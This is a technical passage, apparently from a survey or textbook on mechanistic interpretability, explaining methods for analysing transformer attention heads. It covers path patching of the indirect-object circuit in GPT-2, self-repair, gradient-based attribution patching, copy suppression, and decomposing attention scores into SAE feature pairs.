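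1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the one with unrelated names, and store every activation.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the sender's output taken from the other sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and the normalisation respond.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to that value. Let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

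Because the second step holds the other heads fixed, the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLPs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the method into a way to state and test claims about which paths in a model matter.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching three heads greatly lowered the logit difference. These were heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero). From the last token of the sentence, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59.

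To check that these heads copy the name, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of various names by each head's OV circuit and converted the results into logits. For all three heads, the original name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference instead. These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the logits of those names.

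To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", Wang and colleagues repeated the search with the name movers' queries as the receiver. Four heads had a clear effect: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. From the last token, their attention to the second "John" averaged 0.51. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The four heads therefore shift the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence.

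These heads could be marking either the name "John" or the place where it first appeared. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. These sentences varied which name was repeated and whether it first appeared before or after the other name. The table gives the resulting logit differences, where a negative number means the model preferred "John".

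| Repeated name in the other sentence | Same order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | -0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | -1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | -3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. The measured effect in the table also depends heavily on the choice of the other text. A researcher who used only unrelated names in the same order would see the logit difference fall by about 31% and miss most of what these heads do. The position information seems to be relative, since longer introductions that kept the two occurrences of "John" equally far apart left the logit difference at 3.57.

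One step earlier in the circuit, Wang and colleagues patched the values of the S-inhibition heads and found four heads that act at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John". The other two are induction heads and attend to "went", the token after it. A standard induction head would use this to predict "went" again. Here, its output mainly gives later heads the position of the earlier "John", so the name "induction head" describes its role in this task poorly. Path patching also identified which induction mechanism these heads use. Two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, acted through the induction heads' keys, and no head had a significant effect through their queries.

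The full circuit contains 26 heads and kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with averages. A smaller version without the negative heads and some others came even closer to the full model's score, so the 87% alone is not strong evidence that the circuit is complete. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the logit differences. These remained similar when the heads were selected at random, but they were up to 3.09 apart for some selections chosen to expose a gap, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use.

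The circuit did support a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" should make it err more often. The model originally gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 0.7% of cases. Adding a sentence about Mary raised this to 23.4%, while the rate with an added sentence about John was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues noted that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

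### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. This small drop understates how much these heads normally contribute to copying the answer, because the rest of the model changed when they were removed. The negative name movers pushed against the right name less, and head 10.7 even began to push towards it. Several other heads that had contributed little before now did most of the copying. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these and called them backup name movers.

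Researchers measure this kind of self-repair by comparing two effects. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit, with all later components held fixed. Its total effect also includes their response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

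In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same phenomenon in a 7-billion-parameter model. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts by replacing the layers' outputs with outputs from other prompts. When they ablated middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

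Part of the compensation came from another attention layer whose contribution grew. Another part came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and lowered it less after the ablation. This second kind of compensation doesn't mean that another component replaced the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3. That is the head's net effect, and its direct effect of 1 overstates it.

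Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on general text, using 1 million tokens for their main experiment. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Part of the cause was normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head often shortens the vector, which lowers the divisor to $S'$ and enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

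$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the original logit is 15 and the lost direct effect is 0.5. If the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. This 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this figure as rough.

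The choice of baseline also affects the divisor. On tokens where one head in the small model Pythia-160M had a large direct effect, replacing its output with output from another text shrank the divisor 90.66% of the time, compared with 98.75% for an average and 100% for zeros. For a different head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the logit of a token the head had been supporting. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros or holding the divisor fixed during ablation.

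They also question whether backup heads are really spares. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when nothing has been ablated. Perhaps several heads can do the same job, and the later ones do it only if an earlier one has not already done it. This idea does not fit every head, since the model did not appear to compensate for the loss of previous-token or induction heads.

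More recent evidence suggests that some apparent repair comes from a process that runs all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about -0.2 between their contributions. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so this process cannot explain its backup name movers.

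Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation still identifies many important heads. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, and these can still stand out even if ablation underestimates their effect. Ablation is least reliable for borderline heads and for heads like the name movers, where the repair is nearly perfect.

### Gradient estimates and saturated attention

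Patching every component separately requires a run for each one. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by assuming that the output changes in proportion to the activation:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{other}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

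The gradient comes from the clean text. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a variant called edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of the connections between components instead of the components themselves.

The assumption fails badly for queries and keys when softmax is saturated. If a key has an attention weight of $A$, the slope of that weight with respect to the key's own score is $A(1-A)$. At a weight of 0.99, the slope is only about 0.01, so a small change in the score has almost no effect, but a patch can change the score by a large amount. With only two keys, a weight of 0.99 means that the first key's score is about 4.6 higher than the second's. If patching lowers it by 9.2, the weights swap, and the first key's weight falls by 0.98. The gradient predicts a fall of only $9.2 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.09$, which makes the key that decides where the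 head attends look nearly irrelevant.

Kramár and colleagues correct this in their method AtP\* by recomputing the softmax. For a query, they combine the patched query with the original keys to get the new attention weights, and use the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{query}} = \sum_k \left(A_{qk}^{\text{patched}} - A_{qk}^{\text{clean}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{qk}}$$

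In the two-key example, the formula uses the true change of 0.98. For a patched key, the estimate also adds up the changes for every query that can attend to it. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It is still an approximation, because the effect of the weights on the output may also be nonlinear. On Pythia-12B, the corrected method missed far fewer important queries and keys than the original.

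A different error occurs when a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is -0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is -0.99, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component appears one-tenth as important as it is. AtP\* reduces this risk by recalculating the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the results. This requires one backward pass per layer.

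Kramár and colleagues recommend using the gradient estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching those components shows which effects were overestimated. Components with underestimated effects may rank too low to be patched, so the researchers also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

### From one kind of sentence to general text

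The result of even an accurate intervention applies only to the texts the researchers used. In the sentences about Mary and John, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right answer, which seems a strange behavior for training to produce. Wang and colleagues speculated that it helps the model hedge against mistakes that would incur a high loss, but they could not determine whether this was right from one kind of sentence.

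*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and proposed that the head corrects mistaken copying by earlier layers. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In a sample from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, 80% met the paper's criteria for this behaviour.

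The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the logits. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. To test the QK circuit, they used query vectors that each represented a prediction of a single token. In 95.72% of cases, the highest-scoring key was the one for that token.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept a contribution only if it came from one of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part that lowered that token's logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, and compared this with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

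$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{direct effect removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. This is much stronger support than a few clear examples would give, because the average covers general text, including cases where the account does badly. But the figure measures only the head's direct effect, and the account does not predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. The test of where the head attends was also fairly lenient. When McDougall and colleagues restricted the query vectors themselves to the directions of predicted tokens, they recovered less of the behaviour.

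Copy suppression also explains the earlier results. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. Without the name movers, 10.7 has less to suppress, and its negative effect on the prediction of "Mary" disappears. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. Head 10.7 also had the strongest negative copying score in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens. The heads that Olsson and colleagues found, with good prefix matching but negative copying, may therefore also be performing copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues saw signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and some Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

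The backup name movers are less well understood. They attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, so something in the name movers' output must reduce this attention. McDougall and colleagues removed the obvious candidate, the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", from the signal that reached the backup heads' queries, but most of those heads contributed about as much as before. The interventions showed that the backup heads respond to the name movers, but not which part of the signal they respond to.

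## Explaining an attention score as a sum of feature pairs

QK attribution splits a head's attention score into a sum. Each main term pairs one feature at the query position with one feature at the key position, so a reader can see which pairs raised the score and which lowered it. This is more specific than patching the head's query, which can show that attention depends on something at the query position but replaces everything the head reads there at once.

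In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote attention scores as sums over pairs of SAE features. Kamath and colleagues combined this decomposition with a method for finding the heads that matter for a particular output, and tested some of the resulting explanations on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Multiplying out the score

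An SAE describes the residual-stream vector at a position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error. At the query position this gives

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i^q\, d_i + b + \varepsilon_q$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i^q$ is how strongly the feature is active there, $b$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The key position has the same form, with activations $a_j^k$ and error $\varepsilon_k$. The score is bilinear, so putting both sums into its formula and multiplying out gives

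$$\begin{aligned} \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s(q,k) = {} & \sum_{i,j} a_i^q\, a_j^k\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j && \text{(feature pairs)} \\ & + \sum_j a_j^k\; b^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \sum_i a_i^q\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, b + b^\top W_{QK}\, b && \text{(bias)} \\ & + \varepsilon_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k + (x_q - \varepsilon_q)^\top W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_k && \text{(error)} \end{aligned}$$

A feature pair contributes the product of the two features' activations on this text and $d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The factor $d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. The contribution is zero if either feature is inactive, and it can be negative.

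Kamath and colleagues treat normalisation as linear for a given text by dividing every part of the vector by the number the model used on that text. The terms still add up to the score, although removing a feature would change that number and slightly rescale the other terms. Rotary position encoding makes $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between the two tokens. The matrix is still fixed for any one pair of positions, so the derivation holds, but the distance can affect the score without appearing in the list as a feature.

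If 100 features are active at each position, a single score of a single head is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest. It helps to check how much of the score these terms cover, because many small terms can add up. If only the 10 largest are read, the 9,990 others would together add about 2 to the score even if they averaged only 0.0002. Summing all the terms that involve a given feature also shortens the list, but it shows only that feature's total contribution, not which features it matched.

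### The score for "Sue"

In the "Aunt Mary" example, the head gave the key "Sue" a score of 4. Suppose that QK attribution splits this score as follows:

| Feature at the last "Mary" (query) | Feature at "Sue" (key) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 2.0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1.5 |
| "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 |
| Bias | Name | 0.6 |
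| Error terms | | -0.2 |
| Total | | 4.0 |

The numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues found these kinds of interaction when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a similar text about Aunt Mary Sue. The first row is ordinary induction. The second row gives a separate reason to attend to the same token, and the bias row means the head favours names whatever the query is.

The small cross term in the third row shows that the first two rows are separate matches. If the head instead compared one general property, such as "has something to do with Aunt Mary", with all four features as weaker or stronger signs of it, each contribution would be a query-side number times a key-side number. Since the matching pairs contribute 2.0 and 1.5, the two cross terms would have to multiply to 3.0, for example 1.73 each. In the invented head, they are 0.1 and 0. Kamath and colleagues also saw no strong cross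 terms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and concluded that the table of contributions had a rank of at least 2, meaning that at least two independent comparisons produced the score.

An error of -0.2 matters little in a score of 4. If the features had contributed 1.0 and the error terms 3.0, the list would have left most of the score unexplained, even if the top feature pairs looked sensible. The total error can also be small because large errors cancel, such as 3.0 on the query side and -3.2 on the key side. Even an SAE that is accurate overall can produce large error terms, because the head's matrices may amplify a direction in which the SAE makes only small mistakes. One therefore has to compute the error terms for the particular head and tokens.

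### Connecting scores to outputs

Explaining one prediction completely would require a list of feature pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, although most of these combinations hardly affect the output. To choose which lists to read, Kamath and colleagues use an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges estimate how much one feature influenced another. Ameisen and colleagues' earlier attribution graphs summed over heads, so an edge between features at two tokens did not show which heads had carried the information. The new graphs give each edge a head loading for every head, which measures that head's share of the influence.

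Take a source feature with direction $v_s$ and activation $a_s$ at position $p_s$, and a target feature one layer later with direction $v_t$ and activation $a_t$ at position $p_t$. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

and each term in the sum is one head's loading. For example, let the source be a "Sue" feature with activation 2 and the target a "say Sue" feature with activation 1.5. A head with an attention weight of 0.844 on "Sue" and an OV factor of 0.5 has a loading of about 1.27. A second head might have a weight of 0.95 but an OV factor of only 0.01, which gives a loading of about 0.03. QK attribution would work equally well on both heads, but only the first is worth explaining here.

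The formula covers only adjacent layers because longer paths quickly become too numerous. In GPT-2 small, information can pass through any of 12 heads in a layer or skip them all. Over five layers this allows $13^5 = 371{,}293$ paths, not counting the different tokens a path could visit. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. A long path becomes a chain of features with a single layer of attention between each feature and the next, so every link has one loading per head.

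With residual-stream SAEs, the steps through MLPs are not linear, so an edge may describe only how the model behaves close to the given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues had kept the interactions between features linear by replacing the MLPs with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using sparse features. Kamath and colleagues tried two other kinds of checkpoint: multi-token transcoders, which imitate whole attention layers, and SAEs on attention outputs. With both, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph.

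### Names of aunts

The simplest example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". A small set of heads carried information from the "Sally" token to the prediction. Based on their QK attributions, these heads seem to use two heuristics, one favouring any name and the other favouring the names of aunts and uncles.

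To test the second rule, Kamath and colleagues changed the strength of the aunt-or-uncle feature (called steering) at "Sally". They changed it only where the heads' QK circuits read it, so the heads could still copy the same information. In the invented example, setting this feature to zero at "Sue" would lower the score by 1.6 and the attention weight from 0.844 to about 0.52. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, removing the feature made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

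They had to steer roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads at once to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. The experiment therefore supports the explanation for the group of heads but does not establish that any single head relies on the aunt-or-uncle feature.

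The induction also requires information about "Aunt" to reach the "Sally" token beforehand. Nearly all the strong edges between these two tokens ran from an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, through the same few heads. The largest contributions to these heads' scores paired a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so the heads do not rely on position alone. If a text contained several titles, the heads would still need a way to pick the nearest. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

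### Opposites

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French text *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with *grand*. Anthropic's earlier attribution graph contained edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but did not show why the meaning reversed. The OV circuit could be part of the explanation. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads in models of various sizes whose OV circuits map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". But such a head would be harmful if it reversed every adjective, so its QK circuit also needs a way to detect when the context requires an opposite.

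The QK attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku pointed to "opposite" features at the query position and "adjective" features at the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to predict a word for "large" and began to predict *petit* or synonyms such as *peu* and *faible*. Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect. The synonyms of "small" suggest that the intervention had a specific effect, because we would have little reason to expect them if it had merely damaged the model.

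*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" in a GPT-2 trained further with a penalty on the number of query-key pairs through which information could flow. Only 0.22% of the pairs stayed active, and the prediction error was close to the original model's 3.48, with a target of 3.50. To find the heads behind each edge between features, the researchers computed one feature's total influence on another, recomputed it with one head blocked, and took the difference. This method counts every route through the head without a checkpoint at each layer, but it needs a separate calculation for each component. Doing this for a whole graph took several hours with the ordinary model and several minutes with the sparse one.

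In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary GPT-2. Draye and colleagues' result agrees only partly with Anthropic's account, though they describe it as agreeing. In the sparse model, the "opposite" features acted mainly at the key position, together with the "large" features, while the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed tokens. The further training may also have changed the mechanism, so the five heads in the sparse model don't show how the more than forty in the original produce the prediction.

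### Multiple-choice answers

In another prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say when the Second World War ended, given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B", and the earlier graph linked this answer to the "B" token without explaining why the heads attended to that token more than to "A" or "C". The QK attributions showed that a "correct answer" key feature interacted with both the query bias and a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore seem to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to choose one.

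Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and adding them to those of A or C. The model's answer changed as they varied the strength of the features, which is evidence that these features influence the choice. The experiment does not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph linked the "correct answer" features to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but SAE errors hid most of the information from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace the computation further.

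### Heads that check a statement

The question "The color of a banana is yellow?" shows why a graph needs head loadings. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the colour is changed to red. The "Yes" comes from a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" from a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong inputs from the "banana" token. Those inputs don't explain why one statement is right and the other wrong, but different heads carry them in the two cases.

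The heads that carried the input in the "yellow" case, called concordance heads, got higher scores when a "yellow" feature at the query was paired with a "banana" feature at the key, and lower scores when the query feature was "red". A second set, the discordance heads, showed the opposite pattern. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected.

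They then took the "yellow" prompt, added one "red" feature to these heads' queries and suppressed one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate steering strengths. Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also reverse the answer, although scaling several had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a right answer may have to pass several checks, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject an answer.

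The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The query had a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which interacted with "5" or "6" at the key. The explanation is more convincing because the researchers found the heads using one kind of statement and saw the same behaviour in another.

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which do not depend on the SAE, also support this explanation. They tended to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. A matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to give a high score when the query and key positions hold similar vectors, while one with mostly negative eigenvalues tends to give a low score. It is still unclear how many kinds of statement these heads can check, and exactly what their OV circuits turn into a signal of correctness.

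### The same analysis on general text

Kamath and colleagues warned that their names for heads described only what the heads did in one prompt. Luger and colleagues studied one of the multiple-choice heads on general text. PCA had separated the three functions of the line-width head, but it didn't help here because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

QK attribution made the head's behavior clearer. In the multiple-choice questions, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers, the key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce matching content. The OV circuit copied information from the attended token. But each example involved different features, and the multiple-choice query feature never appeared together with the sentiment key feature. The head might have one general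 job or several that look alike to a human reader.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. The closest matches also indicated relevant content, although their directions in the residual stream were almost perpendicular to one another. The same was true on the query side. The head's matrices therefore seem to make these features equivalent, which supports the view that the head does a single job. In a similar analysis of the weights behind the line-width head's handling of years, the strongest matches were all about years.

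They conclude that the answer-selection head probably does one thing, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to predict where the head will attend in a new text. "Relevant content" is also so vague that a reader could apply it to many tokens after seeing where the head attended.

In a rhyming text, Luger and colleagues' rhyme-matching head attended from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction would pair "Mary" with "token after Mary", but this head paired an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as in ordinary induction. They also saw other induction heads match opposites, words across languages, the first items of two lists, and "aunt" with "uncle". QK attribution shows that these can all be the same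 mechanism applied to different features.

### Learning which pairs matter

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct the residual stream, including much information that a given head doesn't use. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) instead trained features to reproduce attention patterns, using one network for queries and one for keys in each layer they studied. Differences between scores therefore barely affect the training when softmax reduces those scores to almost zero.

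In the second step, they built a table of the contribution that each query feature and key feature would make to each head's score. They trained a mask $M$ over its entries, with a penalty that pushed unnecessary ones towards zero:

$$s(q,k) \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i^q\, a_j^k\, M_{ij}\, T_{ij}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the entry for one head. They did not simply keep the largest entries, because a large entry may pair two features that never occur together or are always weak. The mask also has to fit real text, where such pairs make no difference.

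Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, each table had about 69 million entries. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000, and the model kept almost all its performance when it used the reconstructed patterns. The 99.9% figure looks more impressive than it is because most of the features never became active. Among pairs of active features, they put the share removed at 80% to 90%. They measured performance against a model with its patterns set to zero, which they note does relatively little damage anyway.

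Few features stayed active. Layer 10 had 270 for queries and 466 for keys, and layer 2 had 144 for queries and 524 for keys. Attention may depend on far fewer properties than the residual stream contains, although the authors caution that better training might have kept more features active.

The researchers also tested the method on heads whose behaviour was already known. For the name mover head 10.0 and the copy-suppression head 10.7, the most active pair combined a query feature with a key feature for names. A second query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, also led heads to attend to names. The two query features did not affect head 10.0 equally, so apparently redundant name movers may partly specialise in different situations. Some query features were active on a large share of tokens and looked meaningless until the researchers checked which key features they paired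 with most strongly. One of these key features was active only on the beginning-of-text token, so the query feature probably directs heads to that attention sink when they have nothing to copy. Many other features and pairs remained hard to interpret.

### Turning pairs into rules

A list of feature pairs explains an attention score in one text only. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to derive rules that predict a head's output on any text, in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for pairs of input features that would activate each output feature. A skip-gram rule such as "[If] … [then]" predicts that the output feature should be active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. For such a rule, the pair must have a positive QK contribution, and the earlier token's feature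 must activate the output feature through the OV circuit.

For each output feature, they considered 10,000 candidate pairs and ranked them either by weight or by a gradient computed on a small amount of text. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although the rules worked less well in later layers. Ranking by gradient found more of the active cases with fewer rules but produced more false alarms. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts on which a feature was most active with random texts on which it was inactive, leaving out weak activations.

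Some features also depended on what was absent. One was active at the end of web addresses, following the rule "[://] … [com]". If "twitter" appeared in the text, it drew attention away from "://" and weakened the output feature. Someone reading only strong examples would see many web addresses and probably not notice that Twitter's were missing. To test such distractors, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that activated a feature in the first layer. On average, the activation fell further with each copy.

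The frequency of absence rules is less certain. Friedman and colleagues variously report them in over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features, and they checked only the top-ranked pair for each feature to get these figures. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. The researchers also found a few counting rules, such as one for a feature that was usually more active when "games" appeared several times.

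These rules all assume that the feature that attracts attention is also the one the head copies, which is often false. For example, a head can select the previous token by its position and output whether that token is an adjective. The rules also treat each feature pair separately, so they can fail when another pair's negative contribution cancels the first pair's.

### Feature tables without any text

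Since $d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j$ does not depend on the text, one can compute it for every feature pair without running the model. Liu and Deng (2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*) did this for SAEs from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using the attention layer right after each SAE. They normalised each feature direction on its own, computed its query and key vectors, and took the dot product of every query with every key. They then applied softmax to each row, as if a query had to divide its attention among all the SAE's features.

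They picked out two kinds of feature from these tables. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to its top ten key features in at least one head. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention from each of its top ten query features. In Gemma 2, the number of these features rose and fell every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between layers that attend to nearby text and layers that attend to the full text. Llama 3.1 has no such alternation, and its feature counts did not oscillate.

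To check that these features affect attention in real texts, Liu and Deng set each one to zero and compared the effect with that of removing another feature of equal length that was active at the same token. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more in at least 93% of pairs, and in the median pair the change was 43 to 2,161 times as large, depending on the layer and model. Removing a key hub had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs, and in the median pair the change was 9 to 37 times as large.

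These results are strong for an analysis that uses only weights, but they concern the influence of single features. They don't show that a query specialist attends to the ten key features that the table predicts. Wynroe and Sharkey's objections apply here too, because the table omits how strong each feature usually is and how often two features occur in the same text. In a real text, a key also competes only with the other tokens present, not with every feature in the SAE. The tables are probably more useful for choosing which features to test than for explaining a particular attention weight.

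### When the list of pairs misleads

Most of these methods depend on someone else's choice of features, usually those of an existing SAE, and that choice affects even the ranking of the terms. Suppose an SAE replaces the "Mary" feature with four narrower ones and the "token after Mary" feature with five, all active. The contribution of 2.0 could then split into 20 terms of 0.1 each. The bias term of 0.6 would outrank them all, and the head would seem mainly to favour names, even though the model and the score were unchanged. Summing over related features would correct this if the reader recognised them as related, but the features' labels come from people or language models reading example texts and can be too broad or wrong. Lee and colleagues instead decompose the joint space of queries and keys itself into a few interpretable parts.

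Even when the features are good, a list of feature pairs explains the score for only one key, and the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other keys. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms for those keys, including negative terms, but so far someone has to look for the important terms by hand.

Generalising from a few lists is also risky. The line-width head links the two halves of a year strongly only for years up to 1986, but none of its lists showed this. The attribution for 1776, for example, was correct, but it contained a feature for "776" and nothing about the endings from "987" to "999".

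## Explaining why one token is preferred to another

Softmax depends on the differences between the keys' scores, so a feature pair that adds a lot to one token's score may add just as much to another's and not explain why the head attends more to the first. Explaining an attention pattern therefore requires comparing tokens' scores as well as breaking each score down by feature pair.

### Differences between scores

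For a given query, every attention weight has the same softmax denominator, which cancels when we divide one weight by another:

$$\frac{A_{qk}}{A_{qj}} = \frac{e^{s(q,k)}}{e^{s(q,j)}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \log\frac{A_{qk}}{A_{qj}} = s(q,k) - s(q,j)$$

Anything that adds equally to both tokens' scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Adding the same amount to every key's score leaves all the attention weights unchanged. *Logicbreaks* (2024) proves this property of softmax as a lemma.

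QK attribution gives a sum of terms for each key, so we can subtract one key's sum from another's. In the "Aunt Mary" example, the head gave "Sue" a score of 4 and "Sally" a score of 2. Suppose that the two scores split as follows:

| Query side and key side | "Sue" | "Sally" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" and token after "Mary" | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
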